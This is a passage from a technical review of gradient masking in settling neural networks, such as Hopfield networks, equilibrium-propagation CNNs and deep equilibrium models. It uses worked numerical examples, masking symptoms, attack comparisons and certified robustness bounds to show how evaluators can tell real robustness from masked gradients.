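| 60 | 0.9575 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The derivative grows at first because each update near the ridge almost doubles a displacement. Close to the attractor, each update divides the displacement by six. After 60 updates the derivative is around 10⁻⁴³, but lowering the starting state by just over 0.1 still sends the network to the other attractor.

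The sensitivity is now concentrated at the ridge. Raising the start from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the final state by about 1.9, an average slope of 9.6. After 20 updates, the slope at a start of 0 is 2²⁰, or about a million, and almost all of the change happens within a few millionths of 0. The gradient at 0.1 does not reflect this steepness. The network now behaves much like the nearest-neighbour classifier that originally illustrated gradient masking, which is flat except for a jump at the boundary.

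A real network may settle much more slowly than this one. If displacements in the slowest direction shrink by only 1% per update, 55% of the displacement is left after 60 updates and 8% after 250, so the gradient does not vanish in a run of practical length. But the slowest direction increasingly dominates the gradient. Suppose each update multiplies displacements by 0.5 in one direction and by 0.9 in another. After 60 updates, the first direction contributes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ as much as the second, too little to change their sum in single-precision arithmetic. Following the gradient then pushes the state along its slowest direction, but the nearest ridge may lie in a different direction.

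An attacker can partly avoid the weakened gradient by differentiating an earlier state. In the example, the derivative of the third state is 3.94 and has the same sign as that of the sixtieth. Athalye and colleagues propose another remedy for loops that transform an image before classification. They write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and then search over z without differentiating through the loop. This requires a continuous family of images that the loop leaves unchanged, but the attractors of an associative memory are usually isolated points, which do not form such a family.

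Betteti, Bullo and colleagues (2024) object in *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* that the usual account of recall never explains how an external input becomes an initial condition, although the two "play distinct roles" in a dynamical system. A constant additive input can distort the landscape so much that a mixture of memories retrieves none of them. An older, intermediate scheme avoids this by clamping the input briefly and then removing it. For an attacker, this scheme behaves like the starting-state case, because the image affects the result only through the state at the moment of removal, and every later update shrinks that effect.

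### The image as a clamped input

A clamped image tilts the energy landscape throughout settling, so the equilibrium still depends on the image after the network has settled.

Adding a clamped pixel x to the same unit gives

s = tanh(2s + x)

If the network starts from s = 1 for every value of x, it again settles at 0.9575 when x = 0. The derivative of the state with respect to x is 0.071 after one update, 0.093 after two and 0.0995 after four, and then stays close to 0.0998. Near the attractor, the updates sum the Neumann series 0.083 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/36 + …), which converges to the implicit derivative.

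After 60 updates, the derivative is 0.0998 when the image is clamped and about 10⁻⁴³ when the image is only the starting state, although the attractor and the state Jacobian there are the same in both cases. Convergence alone is therefore not enough to make a gradient vanish. Mansingh and colleagues worry that it might be in the EP-CNN, but the image is clamped in that model, so a vanishing gradient would need some further cause, such as saturation.

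### Folds

The derivative at x = 0 makes the clamped network look much safer than it is. The label changes when the state falls from 0.9575 to below 0. A straight line with the slope at x = 0, which is 0.0998, reaches zero at x = −9.6, but the label changes at x = −0.533.

The straight line misses this because it follows only the upper equilibrium, not the ridge. At x = 0 the valley floor is at 0.9575 and the ridge is at 0. Lowering x brings them closer, to 0.802 and 0.585 at x = −0.5. At x = −0.533 they meet at 0.707 and both disappear, which is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond the fold only the lower equilibrium remains, so the settled state jumps from 0.707 to −0.987.

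| x | Upper equilibrium | Derivative | Where a straight line predicts the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.958 | 0.0998 | −9.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.930 | 0.184 | −5.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.873 | 0.452 | −2.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.802 | 1.25 | −1.1 |
| −0.53 | 0.738 | 5.2 | −0.67 |
| −0.5328 | 0.711 | 47 | −0.55 |

The gradient grows before the jump because the implicit formula divides by 1 − Jₛ, which is 0.83 at x = 0 and reaches zero at the fold. Close to the fold, the derivative is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so it grows tenfold when that distance shrinks a hundredfold. Silva adds that in DEQ training this amplification reaches a weight's gradient only if the weight can push the state along the nearly singular direction. The same condition applies to pixels in an attack. If the pixels cannot push the state towards a fold, the fold does not affect the input gradient, and the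 attacker cannot use it either.

The size of the gradient far from a fold is a poor measure of the distance to that fold. Raising the feedback weight from 2 to 4 deepens the valleys and makes the derivative at x = 0 about 74 times smaller (from 0.0998 to 0.0014), but it moves the fold only four times as far away (from −0.533 to −2.15). The network with stronger feedback is more robust, but the gain is much smaller than the drop in the gradient would suggest.

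Attractors also appear and disappear in larger networks. Essex and colleagues followed the attractors of their 81-neuron network as it learned six random patterns, and found that bifurcations, qualitative changes in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies, create memories and abruptly destroy them. They replaced the original piecewise-linear activation function with a smooth one so that they could study these changes with standard theory. In their study the weights changed and no image was clamped during recall. But a clamped image is also a parameter of the settling equation, so changing it can also cause bifurcations.

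Betteti and colleagues make that possibility explicit by letting the image modify the weights. Their model scales each stored memory's share of the weights by a saliency, which measures how well the memory matches the image. A memory is an equilibrium only if its saliency exceeds 1. When several memories exceed 1, each is stable only above a second, higher threshold. If none does, the network settles at zero, which they call a confusion state. An attacker could therefore try to push the correct memory's saliency below a threshold instead of pushing the state out of its basin. *Memory flows* (2026) extends the model to sequences of memories and reports that the extended model's state converges to a single equilibrium for any fixed input, so the implicit formula applies wherever that equilibrium is smooth and stable.

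Some settling networks have no folds. With a feedback weight of 1 or less, the one-unit network has exactly one equilibrium for every x. The uniqueness condition that Montanari and colleagues cite also rules out folds in larger Hopfield networks. Such a network's label can change only when the equilibrium moves continuously across the readout's decision boundary, much as in an ordinary feedforward network.

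A label can also flip without a fold when there are several attractors. Suppose the clamped network starts from 0.1 instead of 1. Lowering x raises the ridge, which passes the starting state at x = −0.0997. Below that value, the network settles in the lower valley, although the upper one still exists. At x = −0.0996, just before the flip, the derivative of the settled state is only 0.133, with no sign of the growth that precedes a fold. The unrolled derivative reveals the ridge temporarily, rising to several thousand at around the thirteenth update before falling back to 0.133 as the state settles. Real networks usually start from a fixed state, so a small, steady gradient doesn't prove that no boundary is near.

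### Why PGD can use a tiny gradient

Because PGD discards the gradient's length, a two-pixel gradient of (3, −4) × 10⁻¹² gives the same step as a gradient of (3, −4). The step direction is (+1, −1) under an l-infinity limit and (0.6, −0.8) under an l2 limit. In the clamped example, the derivative is positive from x = 0 to the fold, so eight steps of 0.075 move the pixel to −0.6 and flip the label, even though the derivative was only 0.0998 at the start.

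This scale invariance holds only while the computer can represent the gradient accurately. Single-precision arithmetic, which most neural-network software uses by default, has no positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The derivative in the starting-state example falls below this a few updates after the sixtieth and becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged. Laborieux and colleagues used 250 updates for their free phase, after which the true derivative in this example would be about 10⁻¹⁹¹. Double precision could represent the derivative until roughly the 420th update.

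An l2 attack fails sooner because it squares the entries to compute the gradient's length. In single precision, the square of a number below about 10⁻²³ rounds to zero, although the number itself is representable. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry before squaring avoids this. Some programs also add a small constant to the length to prevent division by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁷, a gradient of length 5 × 10⁻¹² produces a step 20,000 times too short. Both failures are caused by the software and are not evidence that the network is robust.

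A saturated loss can damage the gradient before backpropagation reaches the settling network. Suppose there are two classes and the correct class's logit is ahead by 20. The exact derivatives of the cross-entropy loss are about −2 × 10⁻⁹ for the correct logit and +2 × 10⁻⁹ for the other. In single precision, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative for the correct logit is zero, while the other stays nonzero. PGD then loses the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit and follows only the part that raises the wrong one. Normalising can't restore the missing part. Using the wrong logit minus the correct one as the loss avoids the problem, because its derivatives are −1 for the correct logit and +1 for the wrong one, however large the lead.

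For feedforward networks, *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) had already proposed a defence that drives units into the flat parts of their activation functions. The paper's iterative attack kept changing the image until its distance from the original levelled off, but in most cases it failed to fool the network. Starting from the image that the network classified most confidently, the attack succeeded in only five cases, even after 1,000 iterations. The paper attributed these failures to the flatness of the map from input to output.

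*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) reported that the nonzero gradient entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those of the ordinary network, which suggested that they were rounding errors or at least numerically unstable. A normalised attack can use a very small gradient, but normalising a rounding error gives a full-sized step in a meaningless direction. The comment argued that attacks using estimated gradients or none at all might still succeed, and that nobody had yet ruled out numerical limits as the explanation for the robustness.

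### Units with exactly zero slope

The slope of tanh never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. Many networks trained with equilibrium propagation use clipped activation functions, whose slope is exactly zero outside a certain range. Scellier and Bengio used a hard sigmoid, which equals its input between 0 and 1 and is constant elsewhere. Earlier experiments with convolutional networks on handwritten digits had found saturated units that could not pass error signals in the nudged phase. Laborieux and colleagues therefore halved the slope:

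σ(z) = max(0, min(z/2, 1))

This unit is flat except for inputs between 0 and 2. Mansingh and colleagues based their software on this implementation, so the EP-CNN they attacked probably has clipped units too. E P and Srinivasan compared the hard sigmoid with ReLU6, which is flat below 0 and above 6. They found ReLU6 more accurate and used it for their final results.

Clipping can hide a fold completely. Suppose s = σ(4s + x), with x = −1 and a start of s = 1. The unit's input is 3, so its output stays at 1. Lowering x has no effect until x = −2, where the input reaches the edge of the flat region. Just below that value of x, the state drops slightly below 1, feedback pushes it further down, and the network settles at 0. The derivative is exactly zero from x = −1 right up to the jump, so neither higher precision nor normalisation can turn it into a useful direction.

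A large network is less likely to lose its whole gradient this way. Ordinary ReLU networks also contain many units with zero slope, and PGD attacks them successfully through the others. A pixel's gradient is zero if every first-layer unit it reaches is clipped, because no signal can pass back to that pixel. Equilibrium propagation also needs error signals to reach the first layer to train it. If training has worked, those signals got through for at least a good share of the training images, and the input gradient takes the same route plus one more step to the pixels. The gradient may still be blocked for individual images, and counting the clipped units at equilibrium would show how many are affected.

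Clipping isn't essential to the method either. *Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations* (Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) used a smooth activation function in its convolutional networks and replaced max pooling with softmax pooling. The slope of the activation function can be very small, but it is not exactly zero over any range.

### Wrong gradients and uninformative gradients

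A gradient can be wrong, meaning that it is not the derivative of the classifier under attack, or correct but uninformative, meaning that the loss around the image can't be used to locate the adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues call both cases shattered gradients, and they include differentiable operations whose gradients do not lead to the highest loss overall. For a settling network, the two cases need to be distinguished because they have different remedies.

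A fold can produce a wrong gradient even in the simplest network. Just past the fold, the state stays for many updates near where the equilibrium used to be. At x = −0.533, starting from 1, the clamped tanh network takes roughly 300 updates to leave that region. If the classifier stops after 250, the state is about 0.69 and the residual is below 0.001, which would count as converged under a loose tolerance. The implicit formula gives a derivative of about −11 there, but the true derivative of the 250th state is positive and in the hundreds, so PGD with the implicit gradient would move the pixel away from the flip. The range of x in which this happens is very narrow with 250 updates and wider with fewer.

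For a correct but uninformative gradient, add a second unit that responds to the same pixel:

s₁ = tanh(2s₁ + x), s₂ = tanh(x), score = s₁ − 0.2s₂

The first unit starts from 1, and the network is right as long as the score is positive. At x = 0 the derivative of the score is 0.0998 − 0.2, or about −0.1, so an attacker who wants to lower the score raises x. With a limit of 0.6, PGD follows exact derivatives to x = 0.6 and stays there with a score of 0.88. The fold is in the other direction, and at x = −0.54 the first unit has jumped and the score is −0.89.

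The derivative changes sign at about x = −0.21, where the approaching fold begins to outweigh the second unit. A random start within the limit therefore gives PGD about a one-in-three chance of beginning on the useful side. The attacker should also test the image after every step, because beyond the fold the second unit again determines the direction, and the next step can move the image back to where the network classifies it correctly.

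A finite-difference check with a small h separates the two problems. In the lingering network, its result would differ from that of the implicit formula, even in sign, exposing the error. In the two-unit network, it would confirm the gradient that leads to 0.6. In the clipped network, the check and the formula would both give zero. For such a network, the attacker has to look beyond the local slope, and trying x = −2.1 directly would find the flip.

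## Tests that separate robustness from masked gradients

Researchers developed most tests for gradient masking using feedforward networks. These tests can reveal that an attack has missed adversarial examples, but they rarely show whether the gradient was wrong or just uninformative. In a settling network, the attacker can learn more by checking the settling process and the gradient separately.

### Five symptoms of masked gradients

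Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masking, and warn that the list may not cover every case.

**A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The usual one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the full ε along the sign of the gradient at the original image. If FGSM fools more images than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. This symptom doesn't appear when only the one-step attack fails. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a network trained on FGSM images with perturbations of size 16/255 had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 71% on clean images, 88.5% under FGSM at that size and 0% under PGD. The paper therefore treats a large gap between one-step and stronger attacks as another warning sign. But an undefended network in the same experiments also had such a gap, with 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD at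 8/255.

**A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks, so the best white-box attack should do at least as well. If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradient was wrong or uninformative. A weak black-box attack may also miss these examples. The same paper tested Feature Scatter, a published defence based on adversarial training, with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the loss under random perturbations. At 8/255, accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 67% under SPSA, which gave little sign of masking. AutoAttack reduced it to 39%.

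**An unbounded attack does not reach 100% success.** Without a distance limit, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier should withstand the attack. This test would expose the two-unit network described earlier, in which PGD follows a correct gradient away from the fold. PGD would keep raising x, but the score would level off at 0.8, still on the correct side. However, Feature Scatter passed the test, with 0% accuracy under unbounded PGD.

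Masked networks also passed the unbounded-attack test in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021). The experiments used handwritten-digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, which clips the weight gradients and adds noise to protect the training data. An unbounded gradient-based attack fooled three masked networks on every image, although some of the altered images were entirely black. The attack needed an l2 perturbation of 1.34 for one of these networks and 1.20 for an ordinary network, so the masked network looked slightly more robust. But with perturbations of size 1, the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, fooled the masked network on 95.3% of images and the ordinary one on 19.1%.

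**Random search can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within ε of the image. Finding an adversarial example this way after a gradient attack has failed is strong evidence of masked gradients, but finding none means little in high dimensions. Suppose a classifier's score depends on the sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Moving every pixel by ε in the same direction changes the sum by 3,072ε. A uniformly random perturbation typically changes it by about 32ε, and even the best of 100,000 draws typically achieves less than 5% of the possible change.

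**A larger perturbation limit does not help the attack.** The larger limit still allows every image that the smaller one did, so a good attack should gain from it. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD only from 67.5% to 61.5%, while the accuracy of a network adversarially trained with PGD fell from 29.5% to 8%. Of the symptoms that *Measuring the False Sense of Security* checked, this was the clearest hint that something was wrong with Feature Scatter. However, steady accuracy can reflect real robustness if the nearest decision boundary lies beyond both limits.

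Boenisch and colleagues add two comparisons to this list. More attack iterations should increase the success rate, and a white-box attack should succeed more often than adversarial images transferred from a substitute model. In two of their privately trained networks, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten iterations without reaching 100%.

### What AutoAttack and Square Attack can establish

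AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, reducing it when the loss stops improving and returning to the best image so far. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when all logits grow by the same factor, so it avoids the saturated loss described earlier. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface to find a small perturbation that crosses it. All three can fail if the program supplies a wrong input gradient, which would leave only the fourth, Square Attack, useful.

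Under an l-infinity limit, Square Attack starts with vertical stripes that change every pixel by +ε or −ε. It then picks a random square, randomly chooses a new sign for the change in each colour channel inside it, and keeps the new image if the correct class's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The attack needs the class scores. Because its changes are as large as the limit allows, it can jump across a flat region such as the one in the clipped one-unit network.

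Square Attack can require a lot of computation on a settling network. AutoAttack's standard version allows 5,000 queries per image, and each query is a complete settling run. At 30 solver iterations per run, 5,000 queries take 150,000 passes through the layer, compared with the earlier estimate of about 1,200 for the 20-step PGD attack.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed that of the Square Attack run it contains. A lower figure for AutoAttack is not, by itself, evidence that the gradients are sound. The size of the gap shows how much the gradient-based attacks added. If Square Attack leaves 40 of 100 images correctly classified, an AutoAttack result of 39 means the gradient-based attacks fooled the classifier on only one more image, while a result of 25 means they did so on 15 more.

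A small gap can also arise because few adversarial examples remain, and no gap can appear when Square Attack already reduces accuracy to zero. The evaluator should therefore run each component on every image and report the results separately. AutoAttack normally skips images on which an earlier component has fooled the classifier, so its ordinary output doesn't show how Square Attack performs alone.

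All the components must also attack the same classifier that the evaluator scores. Yang and colleagues found that AutoAttack was weaker than ten-step PGD in many of their DEQ tests, partly because AutoAttack had optimised against one settling state while the classifier used another. The upper limit set by Square Attack does not apply when the two states differ.

### Numerical measures of masking

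*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes measures of the degree of masking that require less computation than a strong attack. FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine similarity between the perturbations the two attacks produce. PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive iterations. Low values mean the initial gradient direction soon stops being useful. The paper also measured the average length of the gradient and the error of a linear approximation to a class's logit. Its worst-performing measure was the agreement between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest decision boundary an attack could find.

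The accuracies and similarity values below are for a limit of 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.068 |
| Trained on FGSM images (16/255) | 0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.742 |
| Trained on PGD images (8/255) | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
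| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 39% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.021 |

The paper favours FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity. Unlike gradient length, both separate Feature Scatter from the PGD-trained network. But the undefended network also has low scores, even though PGD fools it on every image, so a low score is suspicious only in a network that appears robust. The paper judged the measures partly by how well they tracked the accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD, which gives FGSM–PGD similarity an advantage because it is built from the same two attacks. The preprint also still contains its author's drafting notes, so its ranking is best treated as provisional.

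Scores vary with the architecture, so the paper recommends first measuring a robust network of the same type. For an EP-CNN, that means a robust EP-CNN, not a ResNet. Even then, a high score can be misleading. In the two-unit network, FGSM and PGD both move the pixel from 0 to 0.6, so similarity and collinearity are both 1. A linear approximation predicts the score at 0.6 to within 2%. All three measures look excellent even though the adversarial examples are on the other side.

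Boenisch and colleagues inspected the gradients of their three masked networks directly and found that most were zero and the rest were extremely large. An average length would have hidden this problem. Counting zeros is especially useful for networks with clipped units.

### Checks for settling networks

Yang and colleagues used several of the following checks on DEQs. The others adapt general numerical tests to settling networks. The full set is a suggested protocol, not an established standard.

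| Check | Wrong gradient | Uninformative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Residual on attacked images | Warns of an unreliable implicit gradient | Does not detect |
| Finite difference with a small step | Detects | Does not detect |
| Finite difference with a step near ε | Cannot identify by itself | Detects along the directions tried |
| Unrolled and implicit gradients compared | Detects, unless both share an error | Does not detect |
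| Settling steps varied separately | Can detect, but not identify the cause | Can detect, but not identify the cause |
| More attack steps and restarts | Unreliable | Often detects |
| Transfer from a feedforward copy | Can detect, but not identify the cause | Can detect, but not identify the cause |
| Square Attack | Can detect, but not identify the cause | Can detect, but not identify the cause |

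The residual comes first because it is cheap. Yang and colleagues use its relative size,

‖f(s, x) − s‖ / ‖f(s, x)‖

which makes models with large and small states comparable. It stayed above 0.75 in one of their DEQs and fell to 0.04 in another. An evaluator should record it on the perturbed image at every PGD step and report the worst cases along with the average. In the one-pixel example s = tanh(0.5s + x), the relative residual after two updates is 7%, and the implicit derivative is 11% below the true derivative of that state. An unrolled gradient remains correct when the residual is large. A small residual is not a guarantee either, because a state that lingers just past a fold can look converged while the implicit gradient has the wrong sign.

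The finite-difference check described earlier uses a small step h, so it tests only whether the gradient is correct. Repeating it with h close to ε tests whether the gradient is informative. For the two-unit network at x = 0, a small h confirms the slope of −0.10, but h = 0.6 gives +1.47, so the score changes in the opposite direction over the attacker's full range. In an image, a random direction is unlikely to reveal such a reversal, so it is better to test the direction towards an adversarial example that Square Attack or a transfer attack has already found. If the small-step test confirms the gradient but PGD misses that example, the gradient was uninformative.

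An evaluator comparing unrolled and implicit gradients should run the complete attack with each and report the share of pixels with matching signs as well as the cosine similarity. The signs matter because they are all an l-infinity attack uses. For one badly converged DEQ, Yang and colleagues more than halved the apparent robust accuracy by replacing the implicit gradient with a phantom gradient, which is a crude approximation. An approximation should not beat an exact gradient by so much, so the result pointed to a problem with the supposedly exact implicit gradient.

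Varying the number of settling steps separately for attacker and defender produces a grid of robust accuracies. If the attacker does better by unrolling fewer steps than the defender runs, the gradient through all the defender's steps is either uninformative or too small for the computer to represent, as can happen in the starting-state example. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison by separately varying the state used to compute the gradient and the state used for classification. They took the lowest accuracy under any attack as the robustness of each version of the classifier.

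The evaluator can also keep the adversarial images fixed and let the classifier settle for longer. If it then labels them correctly, the images exploited a state that had not finished settling. The deployed classifier is still vulnerable to them, and the evaluator must rerun the attack on the longer-settling version before calling it robust.

An evaluation should increase the number of PGD steps until robust accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations in their attacks. Random restarts help when some starting points lead to an adversarial example and others lead away from it. In the two-unit network, where each start has a one-in-three chance of reaching the fold, ten independent starts all miss it only about 2% of the time. The share of useful starting points may be far smaller with thousands of pixels. If the gradient is wrong, extra steps may repeat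 the error.

An evaluator can run a transfer attack by copying the settling network's weights into a single forward pass without feedback, or by training an ordinary convolutional network on the labels the settling network returns. The attack on the copy never differentiates through settling. If its images fool the settling network more often than images made by running PGD on the settling network directly, the settling network's gradients are masked. If they don't, the gradients may still be masked, because the two networks may be too different for the images to transfer well. The choice of copy also matters, since Boenisch and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better from ordinary networks to privately trained ones than in the reverse direction.

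These comparisons mean little if the attack program is broken, so Yang and colleagues also ran their attacks on a DEQ without adversarial training. In most cases, the attacks reduced its accuracy to a few percent or less. This check is harder to do for an EP-CNN, because the model whose reported robustness is in question was itself trained without adversarial training. The closest control is probably a network with the same architecture and settling process, trained with backpropagation.

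### Certified bounds

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving, for a particular image, that no perturbation within ε changes the label. The proof doesn't depend on an attacker's gradient, so masking cannot affect it. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack, so masking can have inflated the latter by no more than the gap between them.

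Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with the range of values it may take and calculates a range for every unit. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is still higher than every other class's highest, the image is certified. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that for a DEQ these ranges are themselves the solution of an equilibrium equation. They restricted the weights so that this solution always exists and is unique. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, write the equations for a layer z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) in this form:

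upper z = ReLU(W⁺ · upper z + W⁻ · lower z + U⁺ · upper x + U⁻ · lower x + b)

lower z = ReLU(W⁺ · lower z + W⁻ · upper z + U⁺ · lower x + U⁻ · upper x + b)

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and U is split the same way. A negative weight reverses the order of the limits, so each equation uses both limits.

The bounds are safe but can be loose. For example, if a single unit follows s = ReLU(x − 0.5s) and x ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the equilibrium is x/1.5, which ranges from 0.267 to 0.4. The interval equations give a range of 0.133 to 0.533, which is three times as wide, because they combine the unit's highest value with the lowest feedback value, although both values are the same s.

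The equations also restrict the network. Iteration is guaranteed to converge for the layer if the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, is below 1. For the bounds, the matrix of absolute values |W| must meet the same condition. In a two-unit network with weights 0.6 and 0.6 in the first row and −0.6 and 0.6 in the second, W has a norm of 0.85 and |W| has a norm of 1.2, so the layer is guaranteed to converge but the bounds are not. Shrinking the weights leaves many of W's singular values close to zero, which limits what the network can represent. Li and colleagues avoid much of this loss by making W orthogonal before they scale it.

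On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Li and colleagues' best model had 50.0% clean accuracy, 37.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 35.3% certified accuracy. Masking could therefore be hiding adversarial examples for at most 2.6% of the test images. They report a certified accuracy of 33.1% for Wei and Kolter's model. Wei and Kolter describe their certified robustness as comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. Li and colleagues' five-run averages are also close, at 35.0% for their DEQ and 34.4% for a seven-layer convolutional network.

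Models with these certificates are much less accurate on clean images. The DEQ that Geng and colleagues trained with phantom gradients had 95.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost twice that of the certified model. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the certified model had 12.0% clean accuracy and 5.6% certified accuracy at the same ε.

Another approach limits how far the equilibrium can move, as Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) did in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*. A DEQ is monotone if the smallest eigenvalue of I − (W + Wᵀ)/2, written m, is positive. It then has exactly one equilibrium for each image. If the image changes by Δx and the equilibrium by Δz, then

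‖Δz‖² ≤ Δzᵀ(WΔz + UΔx) ≤ (1 − m)‖Δz‖² + ‖Δz‖ · ‖U‖ · ‖Δx‖

The first inequality holds because ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change in its input. Rearranging gives ‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖. In the one-unit example, m is 1.5, so the bound is Δx/1.5. This bound is exact, whereas the interval bound was three times too wide.

This bound measures perturbations by their l2 length, which makes it weak against l-infinity attacks. Changing all 3,072 CIFAR-10 pixel values by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74, so the certificate has to cover every perturbation of that length, including those concentrated on a few pixels. Tighter methods solve a large optimisation problem for each image. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) applied them to the first 100 test images of handwritten digits, using a DEQ layer with 87 neurons.

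*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) adds that interval bounds usually give a loose certified radius because errors accumulate in deep networks. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a probabilistic certificate. Li and colleagues object that it needs many samples at test time and usually covers l2 perturbations, not l-infinity ones.

The interval and monotone certificates describe the exact equilibrium, so they need an extra allowance for solver error when a deployed solver stops early. Their conditions also rule out multiple attractors. Equilibrium propagation doesn't keep the weights within these conditions, so the certificates do not apply to an ordinary EP-CNN, and evidence of its robustness has to come from attacks.

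## Attacks on deep equilibrium models and neural ODEs

Small changes to an image can make an ordinarily trained DEQ misclassify it, even though the DEQ usually settles into an attractor. Yang and colleagues trained a DEQ on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, and it classified 92.53% of clean images correctly. Ten-step PGD at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 reduced this to 0%. The readout can also turn any of the solver's earlier states into a prediction, but accuracy fell to 0% at every state from the second iteration onwards. The first state kept 2%, but its clean accuracy was only 38.81%.

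A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) holds the input image fixed while its hidden state settles, so settling does not remove the gradient with respect to the image. To make DEQs robust, researchers have mostly used adversarial training, which generates adversarial images with the current weights and trains the network to classify them correctly. Both this training and the attacks used to evaluate the model rely on the input gradient, so an error in it can spoil both.

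### The joint solver attack

Gurumurthy and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training of DEQs. Their joint method, described earlier, updates the state, the adjoint and the image together. They derive it by treating the attack as maximising the loss over x and s subject to s = f(s, x), with the adjoint u as the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. If all three variables stop changing, the result satisfies the usual first-order conditions for an optimum.

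On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 80 rounds of the joint attack took 1.4 seconds per image, and 20 PGD steps took 4.4 seconds. The accuracies below are for an l2 limit of 1.

| Data | Trained on | Clean | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean images | 99.45% | 80.1% | 65.88% |
| MNIST | PGD images | 99.18% | 96.53% | 95.74% |
| MNIST | Joint-attack images | 99.32% | 95.74% | 96.63% |
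| CIFAR-10 | Clean images | 78.47% | 2.38% | 3.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD images | 54.91% | 37.4% | 36.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint-attack images | 55.54% | 37.31% | 37.77% |

In the first row, PGD missed adversarial examples on about 14% of the images. The table doesn't show whether PGD had too few steps or a poor gradient, but the attack that used less compute clearly did better there. All four adversarially trained models did slightly better against the attack they had trained on than against the other one. The differences are at most 1.2 percentage points, and the smallest is within the variation between runs, but they are a reason to test a DEQ with an attack not used in its training.

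The joint system is harder to solve than the DEQ alone, often needing 50 to 100 iterations instead of 10 to 20. Gurumurthy and colleagues warn that stopping the solver early during adversarial training makes the model much less robust. They found that it converged reliably when the step sizes were small and the eigenvalues of Jₛ were below 1. Adversarial training can push those eigenvalues above 1.

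### A solver that stopped converging

The clearest measured case of masking in a settling network comes from the adversarially trained DEQs of Yang and colleagues. Their main model, DEQ-Large, has 10 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18, a standard feedforward network. They trained it on images from ten-step PGD at 8/255. Broyden's method ran for 8 iterations forward and 7 backward. Implicit differentiation, which the DEQ literature calls the exact gradient, supplied both the adversarial images and the weight updates. They then attacked the final state in several ways:

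| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Implicit | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Implicit | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps | Phantom | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Phantom | 36.39% |
| Square Attack | None | 5.95% |

The model was more accurate under PGD with the implicit gradient than on clean images, and taking a hundred times as many steps didn't make the attack stronger. Replacing the implicit gradient with a phantom gradient cut the accuracy by more than half. Square Attack then fooled the model on nearly all the remaining images. PGD with the implicit gradient had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 74% of the test images, and the attack with the phantom gradient had missed them for about 31%.

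The implicit gradient was wrong because the solver had not found an equilibrium. The relative residual stayed above 0.75 throughout the forward solve.

Adversarial training probably encouraged this failure. It used the implicit gradient to make adversarial images, so the training loss could fall either because the model became robust or because the gradient became useless for attacks. Yang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under the same kind of PGD, which can favour a masked model over a robust one. The network was trained on images that were meant to be adversarial but mostly weren't, which may be why it did slightly better on them than on clean ones.

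Yang and colleagues repaired the convergence in two ways, by giving the solver more iterations during training and by training with the phantom gradient instead of the implicit one. The final column gives the training speed in images per second.

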